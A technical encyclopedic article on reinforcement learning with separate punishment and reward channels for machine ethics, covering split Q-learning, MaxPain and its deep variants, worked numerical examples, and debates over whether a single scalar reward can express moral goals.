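# Separate punishment and reward signals for teaching machines ethical choices

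## Learning from reward, and the idea of scoring good and bad separately

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores. Engineers have trained game-playing programs and mobile robots this way. Researchers in machine ethics, the study of how machines should behave towards people and other machines, have used it to teach programs which actions are morally acceptable. Most give the program a single score for the moral quality of an action. The alternative is to give each action two scores, one for what is bad in it and one for what is good, and to keep them separate for some or all of the process of learning from experience and choosing an action.

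### How an agent learns from one number

The learner is the *agent*, and everything it deals with is its environment. At each step the agent is in some *state* and takes one of the available *actions*. For a delivery robot, the state might be its position and battery level, and the actions might be to go forward, turn or wait. After each action, the environment moves to a new state, perhaps partly by chance, and the agent receives a reward. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. Learning means finding a policy that brings in as much reward as possible over the long run.

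"Over the long run" needs a definition, because an action that earns no reward now may lead to a large one later. Designers usually give later rewards less weight. They choose a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and multiply each reward by γ once for every step of delay, so the total is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … for a run of rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it is one step away and about 3.5 if it is ten steps away. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

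The *action value*, or Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. An agent with correct action values would only have to pick the action with the highest one. At first it has no such values, so it starts from guesses and corrects them. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, makes the correction after every step:

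Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the old estimate. During training the agent occasionally takes a random action, since otherwise it would never try actions that it wrongly rates low.

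Suppose the delivery robot is at a junction and estimates the value of cutting through a meeting room at 2. It takes the short cut, disturbs a meeting and receives −1. It comes out at a doorway close to its destination, where its best action has an estimated value of 10. With γ = 0.9, this experience gives the short cut a value of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, which is 6 more than the old estimate. With α = 0.5, the robot raises its estimate by half the difference, to 5, even though the step itself brought a punishment.

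Standard reinforcement learning represents punishment as a negative number, like the −1 in this example. After each action, the robot receives a *scalar reward*, a single number that covers both reward and punishment. Elfwing and Seymour (2017), in *Parallel reward and punishment control in humans and robots*, describe this as the normal arrangement in robotics, where one controller does all the learning. It is simple, and may be enough for choosing a route. But the robot's new estimate of 5 doesn't show that the action disturbed a meeting. An action that disturbed nobody but led somewhere slightly less useful could have the same value.

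That loss might matter for moral purposes. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, discuss a stock example from philosophy in which someone breaks a dinner promise to save a drowning child. Saving the child is right overall, but the promise was still a reason to go to dinner, and it helps explain why the rescuer feels she should apologise to her friend. A scalar reward records only the net balance of these reasons. Knoks and Slavkovik object that such a signal lets an action be good in only one respect and bad in only one, whereas going for a run, say, is unpleasant and healthy at once.

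### Three ways to separate bad from good

Two-channel scoring replaces the scalar reward with a *punishment channel*, which records only what is bad about an action, and a *reward channel*, which records only what is good. The agent learns separate action values from each channel. Because it can take only one action at a time, it also needs a *combination rule* to turn the two sets of values into one choice. The simplest rule is addition. *A Story of Two Streams* (Lin, Cecchi and colleagues, 2019) uses this rule in its Split Q-learning algorithm. The agent keeps one table of action values for positive feedback and one for negative, adds the two entries for each action, and takes the action with the highest sum.

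None of this settles what goes into which channel, and researchers have settled it in different ways.

One way is to split an ordinary scalar reward by its sign. Wang and Uchibe (2026), in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, write the split as

r⁺ = max(r, 0), r⁻ = min(r, 0)

so that a reward of 3 becomes the pair (3, 0) and a reward of −1 becomes (0, −1). For a single step this adds no information: one of the two numbers is always zero, and their sum is the original reward. The separation does its work over a series of steps. In the robot's case the −1 for the meeting would stay in the punishment channel while the value of the nearby destination built up in the reward channel. The sign split also depends entirely on the *zero point*, the level of the signal that counts as neither punishment nor reward. If a designer subtracts 4 from every score, an action that used to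 earn 3 moves from one channel to the other, and nothing about the action has changed.

A second way is to take harm and benefit from different sources, such as a collision sensor and a record of completed deliveries. Both signals can then be non-zero on the same step, as Lin and colleagues explicitly allow. In *Real World Robot Navigation by Two Dimensional Evaluation Reinforcement Learning*, Okada (2004) gave a mobile robot a reward signal of 5.0 for reaching a goal, and a punishment signal of 1.0 for a collision and 0.01 for every move. The comparison robot, which learned from a single number, received −1.0 for a collision.

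The third way to separate the signals is by moral type. A *normative component* punishes the breaking of a moral norm, and an *evaluative component* rewards praiseworthy acts. Neither measures harm or benefit as such. The case for this division comes from moral philosophy, which distinguishes what is required or forbidden from what is good or bad. According to Knoks and Slavkovik, goodness and badness come in degrees and have a neutral middle, while right and wrong have no degrees and no middle. Some acts are also good without being required. Philosophers call them *supererogatory*, and they do not fit on a scale that runs only from forbidden to obligatory.

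These divisions can lead to different judgments of even a simple act. Suppose a courier cycles along a pavement so that a customer's dinner arrives hot, and one pedestrian has to jump out of the way. Let the benefit to the customer be 3, the harm to the pedestrian 1, and the penalty for breaking a norm 1. Cycling on the pavement breaks a norm. Delivering dinner on time is the courier's job and earns no particular praise.

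| How the designer splits | Punishment channel | Reward channel |
|---|---|---|
| By the sign of the total (3 − 1 = 2) | 0 | 2 |
| By source, harm against benefit | −1 | 3 |
| By moral type, broken norms against praise | −1 | 0 |

The same ride comes out as purely good, mixed or purely bad, depending on the split. Conversely, if the courier stops to help an old man who has dropped his shopping, and the customer minds the cold dinner more than the old man values the help, the total is negative and the sign split gives the act only a punishment. A split by moral type would reward it, provided no norm of punctuality was at stake.

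How much the first two methods differ depends on timing. If the pedestrian's fright and the delivery had fallen on separate steps, the sign split would have received −1 and then 3, and would have sorted them as the source split does. Robot navigation usually works this way, since a robot hits a wall at one moment and reaches its goal at another. A moral assessment tends to combine several considerations into one verdict on an act, so the good and bad have already been netted before the sign split is applied. A result from a robot that learned collisions and goals separately is therefore not automatically evidence about an agent that learns norms and praise separately.

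### Designs that look similar

Two-channel scoring is formally a special case of multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives a separate reward for each of several goals. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, by Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, describes an autonomous vehicle that learns to respect safety, achievement and comfort, and whose behaviour changes with the order in which the designer ranks them. Two-channel scoring differs because it separates good from bad, whereas a separate safety score may still mix them, since an action can do well or badly on safety. Wang and Uchibe make the same distinction in robotics, between older systems that learn a value for each sub-goal and systems that divide all feedback into positive and negative.

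They also distinguish their approach from safe reinforcement learning, which usually gives the agent a separate cost signal and a constraint to satisfy. The cost signal resembles a punishment channel, but safe reinforcement learning aims to prevent violations, often with a mathematical guarantee, whereas a robot with a punishment channel learns from its collisions.

A more common design in machine ethics pairs one task reward with one ethical reward. Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, used a normative reward that reflects how well an action fits social norms, as judged by a trained classifier, and their agents acted more normatively and altruistically than agents trained on the task alone. Designers who merge two such signals typically compute

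r = r_task + w · r_ethical

where w is the *ethical weight*, the factor that sets how much morality counts against the job. There are two numbers here, and still only one moral score. If the ethical reward gives −1 for a lie and +1 for a kindness, an agent that lies once and is kind once ends up, discounting aside, where it would have been had it done neither. Separating ethics from the task does nothing to separate wrongs from good deeds.

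### Two lines of work

The older line of work is in robotics. Okada, Yamakawa and Omori (2001) proposed learning from separate evaluations of reward and aversion in the journal of the Robotics Society of Japan. In Okada's 2004 experiment, a robot 60 centimetres wide could reach its goal by a roomy detour or through a gap of about 95 centimetres. The robot that learned from a single number took the detour at least 95 per cent of the time. The robot with separate channels for reward and punishment learned the short cut but reached the goal somewhat less often. The comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting the signal, because Okada also gave the two-channel robot a much shorter horizon for punishment (a discount factor of 0.1, against 0.9 for reward) and its own rule for exploring. In 2017, Elfwing and Seymour introduced MaxPain, an algorithm that learns worst-case predictions of punishment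 alongside best-case predictions of reward. Wang and Uchibe extended it to robots that navigate mazes, first in *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy* (2024) and again in 2026.

Researchers later combined reinforcement learning with machine ethics, and a 2015 workshop paper by Stuart Armstrong is an early example. The formalism that punishes broken norms and rewards praiseworthy acts dates from 2020. *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) describes a continuum from rules that programmers write by hand to morality that a system learns entirely from data, and places rewards built on moral principles in the middle.

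*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024), a systematic review of work published before 4 January 2024, helps gauge how rare two moral scores are in this second line of research. Its search of seven databases returned 605 results, of which 62 were relevant according to its introduction, or 48 according to its methods section. It lists 22 papers that build ethics into the reward function, eight that modify the policy and three that modify the value function. By type of learning, 14 papers use regular algorithms such as Q-learning, 13 use multi-objective learning, seven infer a reward from human demonstrations or use a variant of that method, and three use constrained or safe learning.

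The review has no category for designs that score good and bad separately. Among papers that put ethics into the reward or the objective, Vishwanath and colleagues found that many added one ethical reward to the task reward. Others treated ethics as a constraint, so that good conduct earned nothing and bad conduct sometimes drew a penalty, which is in effect a punishment signal without a matching reward signal. The figure of 14 is only a rough guide to how many papers rely on a single reward, since "regular" describes the algorithm and not the number of signals. Two-channel designs do appear in the multi-objective group, which includes four papers by the team behind the norms-and-praise formalism. That team tested its agents in a game about carrying rubbish to a bin instead of throwing it at people.

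The review omits the robotics work because its search required a phrase such as "machine ethics", "robot ethics" or "value alignment", which researchers writing about collisions and mazes have little reason to use. Wang and Uchibe, in turn, survey related work on modular learning, neuroscience and safe reinforcement learning in their 2024 and 2026 papers, but none on machine ethics.

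## When two scores lead to different choices from one

Splitting a score into punishment and reward does not by itself change what an agent does. Suppose that on every step the reward r⁺ and the punishment r⁻ add up to the scalar reward r, that both channels use the same discount factor γ, and that both describe the same fixed policy. Write E for the average over chance, and sum over the steps t that begin with action a in state s:

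Q(s, a) = E[ Σ γᵗ (r⁺ₜ + r⁻ₜ) ]

= E[ Σ γᵗ r⁺ₜ ] + E[ Σ γᵗ r⁻ₜ ] = Q⁺(s, a) + Q⁻(s, a)

An agent that adds its two channel values gets the same numbers as an agent with one value, so it picks the same actions. This holds whether the designer splits the signal by sign, source or moral type, as long as the parts add up to the same total.

A learning agent keeps changing its policy, but the result still holds if both channels learn about the same next action. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues analyse drQ, an algorithm that works this way. It finds the next action with the highest summed value and uses that action to update every channel. If the channels share one learning rate, their updates add up to ordinary Q-learning. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that, when the values are stored in a table, each channel converges to its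 correct values for the best overall policy.

The separate channels were meant to help explain a system's choices. The delivery robot's value of 8 for the short cut would appear as 9 in the reward channel and −1 in the punishment channel, so an engineer could see that the calculation included the disturbance.

Two scores lead to different choices from one only if something else also differs: the future used to calculate each channel's score, the discount or learning rate, the experience the channels learn from, or the rule that combines the scores.

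### When each channel plans its own future

If a designer runs Q-learning twice, once per channel, each copy bases its value for the next state on the action that is best according to its own signal. The two actions may differ, and the agent can take only one.

Suppose action B gives +1 and ends the task, while action A leads to a further choice between x and y. There is no discounting. The table compares two versions of that further choice.

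| What x and y give | Correct value of A | Each channel uses its own best action | Reward uses its best, punishment its worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| x: +10, then −12; y: 0 | 0, so choose B | 10 + 0 = 10, so choose A | 10 − 12 = −2, so choose B |
| x: +10; y: −12 | 10, so choose A | 10 + 0 = 10, so choose A | 10 − 12 = −2, so choose B |

In the top row, the agent cannot get the benefit without the harm. The reward channel's 10 comes from x and the punishment channel's 0 comes from y, so the agent chooses A for a combination it cannot have. At A, x is worth −2, so the agent takes y and ends with 0 instead of 1. Using the worst case for punishment, as MaxPain does, avoids this mistake. In the bottom row, the agent could take x and avoid the harm, but the worst-case learner gets 1 instead of 10. Each method of separate learning gives A the same value in both rows, because neither records whether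 the benefit and the harm come from the same choice.

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (2017), give the general form of the top-row error. The sum of two maximums is never smaller than the maximum of the sum, so separate Q-learners overestimate a state whenever they disagree about what to do next. Russell and Zimdars, in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2003), had found that this way of learning leads to worse behaviour overall. They studied an agent built from subagents, each with its own reward, and an arbitrator that picks the action with the highest summed value. The whole agent reaches the best policy if the subagents use Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that updates on the next action the agent actually takes. But, as Juozapaitis and colleagues point out, Sarsa's values also reflect the random actions of an agent that is still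 exploring. A punishment channel trained with it would include harm that the agent causes only while experimenting.

Split Q-learning takes a separate maximum in each channel, and Lin and colleagues present this complete separation as a crucial difference from MaxPain. Split Q-learning still beat ordinary Q-learning in several of their tests, so the resulting overestimate does not always hurt performance.

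Using two scores can also stop an agent from acting at all. Suppose an agent can take a bribe worth 10 that does 12 of harm, do honest work worth 1, or wait, and that either of the first two ends the task. With γ = 0.9, waiting has a value of 9 in the reward channel, because the agent could take the bribe on the next step. It has a value of 0 in the punishment channel, because the agent could do honest work instead. The sum for waiting is 9, against −2 for the bribe and 1 for the work, so the agent waits forever. Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor. In their example, the agent has two goals and can complete only one. Random behaviour does not fix the problem, because the values are wrong. They proved that attractors cannot occur if, for every channel, no action is worse than losing a turn. A punishment channel will rarely meet that condition, since causing harm is usually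 worse than doing nothing for a step.

The same thing happened in an experiment by Juozapaitis and colleagues. Their agent moved around a small grid with cliffs, gold worth 10 and a treasure worth 15 that ended the episode. An agent that maximised the values for each channel separately reached the cell directly below the treasure and walked into the wall until time ran out. Its gold values were calculated as if it would go back for the gold, and its treasure values as if it would also take the treasure. Agents that updated all channels using the same next action learned the best route.

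Laroche and colleagues tested two alternatives in Pac-Boy, a maze game with 1 point for each fruit and a penalty of 10 for touching a ghost. The first values each action as if all later actions were random. This avoids attractors, but the agent collected fruit poorly near the ghosts, because a random player would often run into them. (In the example with x and y, this method values A at −1 in both rows and always chooses B.) The second values each action under the policy the combined agent will actually follow. That agent scored well and coped with noise. Separate maximums also scored well when the discount factor was low, but became very unstable once there was noise.

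Abel and Ho (2026) make the same point in *The syntax and semantics of goals* with an example that involves no learning. A rat that wants a big cheese and a small blue one takes one path, and a rat that wants the big cheese and a small pink one takes another. Averaging the two paths may send a rat straight to the big cheese and make it miss both small ones. To get all three, the rat has to combine the goals before planning.

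### Different discounts, learning rates and memories

If the channels have different discount factors, the sum of their values is no longer the value of any ordinary discounted reward. Take the discount factors of Okada's robot, 0.9 for reward and 0.1 for punishment, and a plan that will bring a benefit of 1 and a harm of 10 at the same moment. Two steps ahead, the benefit counts as 0.81 and the harm as 0.1, so the plan is worth 0.71. One step ahead it is worth −0.1, and at the moment itself −9. The plan looks worthwhile two steps ahead but not when the time comes to carry it out, though its benefit and harm haven't changed. A single discount factor would shrink both in the same proportion, so the plan's value would never change sign.

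Different learning rates have a more temporary effect. Suppose an action always brings 10 of benefit and 10 of harm, so its true value is 0, and the agent starts from estimates of 0. With a learning rate of 0.5 for reward and 0.1 for punishment, one experience moves the estimates to 5 and −1, a sum of 4. The sum is 5.6 after two experiences and still about 3.5 after ten. With enough repetition it returns to 0, but by then the agent will have done a good deal of harm. Its early preferences also determine which other actions it tries.

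A punishment channel that stores only the bad occasions can keep overestimating harm. If an action does 10 of harm one time in ten, its average harm is 1, but the channel will learn a harm of 10. A channel can also underestimate harm if its input covers only part of the situation and leaves out the signs that harm is coming.

Lin and colleagues built in some of these differences to imitate biases in people with psychiatric and neurological disorders. Each channel has one factor that makes old estimates fade and another that weights new signals. In the variant for Parkinson's disease, the weight is about 100 for punishments and about 1 for rewards. But a weight alone does not require two channels, because an agent that multiplies every punishment by 100 and then adds it to the reward is an ordinary scalar learner with a different scalar reward. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making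 in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) makes the general point that ordinary single-objective algorithms can solve problems whose objectives are combined in a weighted sum.

### Rules that do not add

The separation matters more if the agent combines its values in some other way, for instance by letting one channel decide and using the other only to break ties, or by setting a limit on punishment. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a single reward that depends only on the current state and action can reproduce a rule's full ranking of policies only if some weighted sum would give the same ranking. Apart from degenerate cases, such a reward can't reproduce the rankings given by tie-breaking rules, limits, or rules that look at the worse of two scores.

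One reason is that the past can matter under such rules. Suppose a rule tolerates up to 5 units of harm in total. Whether one more small harm is acceptable depends on how much the agent has already done, and the current state may not show that. The usual remedy is to add a running total to the state. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) points out that the agent must then keep receiving its rewards after training ends. For an ethical agent, this means a person or program has to keep scoring its conduct while it is in use.

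Designers also have to decide whether to apply the rule to averages or to each run. Suppose the two numbers are benefits to two people, the rule scores an outcome by the smaller benefit, and a gamble gives (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability. The average is (2, 2), which scores 2. But in every run one of them gets nothing, so each run scores 0. With a weighted sum, averaging before scoring gives the same result as averaging after.

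### Where zero lies

In an endless discounted task, adding a constant c to every reward does not change which policy is best for a scalar learner, because it adds c + γc + γ²c + …, or c/(1 − γ), to the value of every policy. If rewards run from −3 to 5 and γ = 0.9, adding 3 to each reward raises every value by 30. But the rewards now run from 0 to 8, so a channel that collects only negative rewards is empty, and any special treatment the designer had planned for punishments, such as a worst-case estimate or a heavier weight, has no effect.

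Choosing the zero point is therefore a moral decision. Suppose an agent passes someone who has fallen over. The designer can score helping as +1 and walking on as 0, or helping as 0 and walking on as −1. The gap is 1 either way, but on the first scale helping is a good deed and walking on is blameless, while on the second helping is expected and walking on is wrong. Now suppose the agent gains 1.5 on its task by walking on, and counts punishments double. On the first scale, walking on scores 1.5 and helping scores 1, so the agent walks on. On the second, walking on scores 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 and helping scores 0, so the agent helps. Without the doubling, it would walk on in both cases.

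Scalar theory offers only limited guidance on where to put the zero. Abel and Ho stress that a single reward of, say, 7 has no meaning by itself, since the numbers matter only through the preferences they produce. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) offers slightly more guidance by comparing histories of different lengths, including an empty one with a value of 0. A designer may then rescale the rewards but not shift them, and an event has a negative reward if the designer would prefer that nothing had happened at all. Shifting the rewards by adding a constant bonus per step can change behaviour in a task that the agent is able to end, because the agent collects more reward by delaying the end.

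That test doesn't settle the case of the person on the ground. Walking past may be wrong even if it leaves the world no worse than if the agent had never come by. The designer needs a view about what people owe each other, which the mathematics of reward does not provide.

### Whether one number can express every goal

In 2004 Richard Sutton stated the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number. In 2021 Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that maximising such a reward is enough to account for intelligence in general. They accepted that agents may have several objectives, but held that a scalar reward can represent both weighted combinations of those objectives and attitudes to risk. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues disputed both the claim and its use as a plan for building AI.

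Bowling and colleagues made the hypothesis precise. They treat a goal as a preference between histories, meaning records of what an agent observes and does, and between gambles over histories. A reward that depends only on the latest step can represent the preference if and only if the preference meets five conditions. Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard axioms of rational choice: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. The fifth requires, roughly, that putting the same event before two futures never reverses the preference between them. They have also formalised the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that this settles the hypothesis as stated. One can still argue that a goal, and a moral goal in particular, need not meet all five conditions.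 Transitivity is the least contentious of the five, since few people defend preferences that run in a circle.

Completeness requires the agent to compare every pair of options, even if it judges them equally good. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that this leaves no room for goals that are incomparable. Vamplew and colleagues add that human moral intuitions seem to come from several values with no common measure. This is a serious objection to scalar reward as an account of morality, but two channels only postpone the problem, because the agent still has to act and its combination rule then ranks the options whether or not they were comparable. The alternative is to let the agent decline to choose. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot getting loose in an automated factory. An agent that has never had to weigh animal safety against production could shut down safely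 or ask a human, if there is time.

The continuity axiom requires that if one outcome is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Someone who thinks that no benefit justifies even a tiny chance of killing a person rejects this. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) showed that if a single outcome is "infinitely bad" in this way and the other axioms hold, the reward must have two numbers. The agent first compares the probability of staying safe, and compares ordinary reward only if those probabilities are equal. Defenders of scalar reward can point out that in any one environment with finitely many states and actions, a large enough finite penalty produces the same best policy. But how large the penalty must be depends on the environment, and a designer may not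 know it in advance.

Limits on expected harm conflict with independence, the principle that mixing two options with the same third option must not change which is better. Suppose an agent maximises benefit while keeping expected harm at or below 1. An option with benefit 4 and harm 2 breaks the limit, so the agent prefers one with benefit 1 and no harm. If a coin toss then decides whether the agent gets its chosen option or nothing, the first option has an expected benefit of 2 and an expected harm of 1. This is within the limit, so the agent now prefers it to the second option, which has an expected benefit of 0.5. Bowling and colleagues use a similar case to argue that such constraints do not always count as goals in their sense. The case could also show a fault in their definition, since people do set limits on risk. But it is hard to defend morally an agent that accepts an option because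 a coin toss might cancel it, and this counts against limits on expected harm.

The condition on time rules out goals in which one action is right only because of another. Suppose a care robot visits two residents in turn, and the designer wants it to address them alike, both by first name or both by title. A reward based on the latest step scores each visit on its own. With the second resident, the first name must score higher than the title if using first names for both is to beat a mixture, but the title must score higher if using titles for both is to beat a mixture. No such reward can do both, and a second channel of the same kind does not help if the agent adds the two. Bowling and colleagues discuss an earlier counterexample with this structure and report that adding memory to the state resolves it, after which one number is enough.

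Whether scalar reward can "express" a goal also depends on what that word means. Skalse and Abate note that for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some scalar reward makes that policy the best one, so scalar reward does very well by this standard. They prefer a stricter standard, on which the reward must also rank all the inferior policies correctly, because a learner in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy and must settle for a good one. By the stricter standard, they contradict what Silver and his co-authors wrote about risk. Someone cautious may prefer a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing. People usually model such caution by applying a curve to the total, so that each extra point counts for less. Skalse and Abate proved that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no reward based on the current state and action can reproduce such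 a curve across all possible histories.

Vamplew and colleagues also make a practical argument, which would hold even if scalar reward could express everything. Engineers are seldom ethicists, people disagree about ethics, and priorities change, so nobody should expect a single number to capture the right trade-offs at the first attempt. Separate values let an overseer see which trade-off led to a bad decision and adjust it. Silver and colleagues suggested that an agent with one reward might develop several internal objectives by itself, but Vamplew and colleagues reply that it is easier to design them in. This argument supports a two-channel design under weaker conditions than the formal arguments do, because even an agent that only adds its channels, and so behaves exactly like a scalar learner, leaves a record of the harm it expected to do.

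## Learning the worst case separately: MaxPain and its successors

Q-learning values a state as if the agent will always take the best action afterwards. Suppose a delivery robot drives along the top of a staircase. The best next move is always to stay on the landing, so Q-learning rates the edge as highly as any other spot. But the robot makes some moves at random while it is learning. If one move in ten is random and there are four directions, it has a 2.5 per cent chance of going over the edge at each step, and about 22 per cent over ten steps. Elfwing and Seymour designed MaxPain because, as they argue in *Parallel reward and punishment control in humans and robots*, such best-case predictions do not always lead to the safest behaviour.

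### How MaxPain learns

After every step, MaxPain updates its reward values and its punishment values by different rules:

Q⁺(s, a) ← Q⁺(s, a) + α⁺ [ r⁺ + γ⁺ max Q⁺(s′, a′) − Q⁺(s, a) ]

Q⁻(s, a) ← Q⁻(s, a) + α⁻ [ r⁻ + γ⁻ min Q⁻(s′, a′) − Q⁻(s, a) ]

The first line is ordinary Q-learning applied to the rewards. In the second, punishments are negative numbers, so the minimum is the value of the most painful next action. The agent scales the two values and combines them to choose an action. On the landing, a move that brings the robot to the edge now has a punishment value of γ⁻ times the full punishment for the fall, even if the robot could easily turn away.

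In 2024, Wang and Uchibe showed the effect of using the minimum in a U-shaped maze on a 9 × 9 grid, where hitting a wall scored −0.1 and everything else scored 0. With γ = 0.9, a learner that used the maximum gave every square a value of 0, because a robot can avoid the walls from any square. A learner that used the minimum gave −1 to squares beside a wall, −0.9 to squares one step further away and −0.81 to the safest squares. The −1 is the discounted total for driving into the wall forever, −(0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + …). The punishment value therefore measures how badly things could go if the agent sought out harm from now on, not how much harm it will suffer. In this maze, it also indicates how far each square is from a wall. A robot that uses these values steers away from walls early, whereas one that uses the maximum avoids only the collision directly ahead.

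In a single training run, the worst-case learner at first reached the end of the maze quickly. It then found two safe squares and stayed there for long periods. The test gave no reward for reaching the end, so the robot gained nothing by leaving those squares.

Elfwing and Seymour tested the full algorithm in a grid world and in a delayed version of mountain car, a standard simulation in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They report that it substantially improved early exploration and learning and made behaviour much safer.

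Worst-case learning does not by itself require two channels. Mahajan (2025), in *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines*, reviews older algorithms that apply it to a single reward. One of them values the next state as

(1 − β) max Q + β min Q

where β sets the degree of pessimism. With a single reward, however, the pessimism extends to benefits. If one move leads to a goal worth 10 and another leads nowhere, a fully pessimistic agent values the position at 0, so the goal never attracts it from a distance. MaxPain can assume the best about rewards and the worst about harm. The cost, as the example with actions A and B showed, is that it also counts harms that the agent would never choose.

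A designer can also keep ordinary Q-learning and raise the penalty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) calculates how large it must be. Suppose that an irreversible mistake leads to failure within H steps, and that failure costs C on every step from then on. The best policy avoids all such mistakes if

C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest ordinary rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, C has to exceed about 1.9 if H is 10, and about 22.6 if H is 30. But this guarantee concerns the best policy, and Elfwing and Seymour's main claim is about how an agent behaves while it is still learning.

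### Deep MaxPain and soft Deep MaxPain

In 2018 Wang, Elfwing and Uchibe introduced Deep MaxPain, which replaces the tables of values with neural networks. It combines policies instead of values. Each channel gives every action a probability:

π_seek(a | s) ∝ exp[ k Q⁺(s, a) ]

π_avoid(a | s) ∝ exp[ k Q⁻(s, a) ]

The sign ∝ means the agent scales the results to add up to 1. A larger k makes the agent favour the best action more strongly. The robot acts on w π_seek + (1 − w) π_avoid, where w is a weight between 0 and 1.

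In the maze experiments, the robot continually compares its reward value with the size of its punishment value, and the channel with the larger number takes control. Suppose a goal worth 5 is 20 steps away, a collision gives a punishment of 0.5, and the discount factors are 0.99 for reward and 0.9 for punishment. The goal is then worth 4.1. The punishment value has a size of 5 beside a wall, 4.5 one step away and 4.05 two steps away, so avoidance controls the robot only within one step of a wall. If the goal is 60 steps away, it is worth 2.7, and avoidance takes over within five steps of a wall. At the start of training the robot has not yet learned about the goal, which may be why collisions fall so quickly early on.

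Soft Deep MaxPain, which Wang and Uchibe introduced in 2024, lets the designer choose how pessimistic the punishment channel is. It replaces the minimum with

−(1/k) log [ average of exp(−k Q⁻(s′, a′)) over the next actions a′ ]

If three next actions are harmless and a fourth brings a punishment of −1, the formula gives −0.36 for k = 1 and −0.86 for k = 10. The result approaches the minimum, −1, as k grows and the plain average, −0.25, as k shrinks. The reward channel uses the mirror image of this formula.

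Their second change deals with a shortage of bad experience. Deep learners store past steps in a replay buffer and train on samples from it. A robot that is good at avoiding walls fills the buffer with safe steps, so its punishment channel has little to learn from. Wang and Uchibe gave each channel its own buffer. They sent a step to the punishment buffer with probability π_pain / (π_pain + π_seek), where π_pain is the policy that would bring the most punishment.

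The tests used three simulated mazes and a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner. The robot received +5 for reaching the goal and −0.5 for each collision. Each method had five runs. Soft Deep MaxPain generally took shorter routes and had fewer collisions than Deep MaxPain or DQN, the neural-network version of ordinary Q-learning. The separate buffers usually helped, though in the hardest maze they led to shorter routes but more collisions than a single buffer.

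But soft Q-learning, which uses a single reward, also beat DQN and Deep MaxPain. It avoided collisions especially well in two of the three mazes when it valued the next state by the plain average over actions. Much of the safety may therefore come from not assuming the best case, and an agent with one reward can also avoid that assumption. The two-channel robots also benefited from a discount factor of 0.99 for reward, while the others used 0.9 for everything. A goal worth 5 that is 30 steps away counts as 3.7 with a factor of 0.99 but 0.2 with a factor of 0.9, so the single-reward robots had much less incentive to head for it. Wang and Uchibe note that the relative performance of the methods was sensitive to such settings.

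Kobayashi, Aotani and colleagues (2019) adapted the idea to robots that make continuous movements. Their reward-punishment actor-critic learns a policy directly, along with separate values for reward and punishment. It balances the two partly according to the immediate signals instead of using a fixed ratio. In a pushing task, an ordinary actor-critic emphasized safety so much that it never learned to push, while the reward-punishment version learned the task and was just as safe.

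### Policies that shape each other

In soft Deep MaxPain the two channels learn apart, and meet only when the robot acts. In June 2026 Wang and Uchibe introduced klDMP, in which each channel also influences what the other learns. The name refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. Each policy pays a price for departing from its companion, which leads to

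π_seek(a | s) ∝ π_avoid(a | s) · exp[ k Q⁺(s, a) ]

π_avoid(a | s) ∝ π_seek(a | s) · exp[ k Q⁻(s, a) ]

Each policy serves as the other's *prior*, meaning the starting probabilities that a channel then adjusts according to its own values.

Multiplying two policies' probabilities, rather than mixing them, can make a robot more likely to choose a compromise. Suppose a robot can take a short cut, keep to the middle of a corridor or retreat. Its reward values alone would give these actions probabilities of 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01, and its avoiding policy gives 0.01, 0.19 and 0.80. An equal mixture gives 0.405, 0.19 and 0.405, so the robot usually takes the short cut or retreats. Multiplying the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives about 0.15, 0.69 and 0.15, so it usually keeps to the middle.

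The priors also enter the learning rules:

Q⁺(s, a) ← Q⁺(s, a) + α⁺ [ r⁺ + (γ⁺/k) log Σ π_avoid(a′ | s′) exp(k Q⁺(s′, a′)) − Q⁺(s, a) ]

Q⁻(s, a) ← Q⁻(s, a) + α⁻ [ r⁻ − (γ⁻/k) log Σ π_seek(a′ | s′) exp(−k Q⁻(s′, a′)) − Q⁻(s, a) ]

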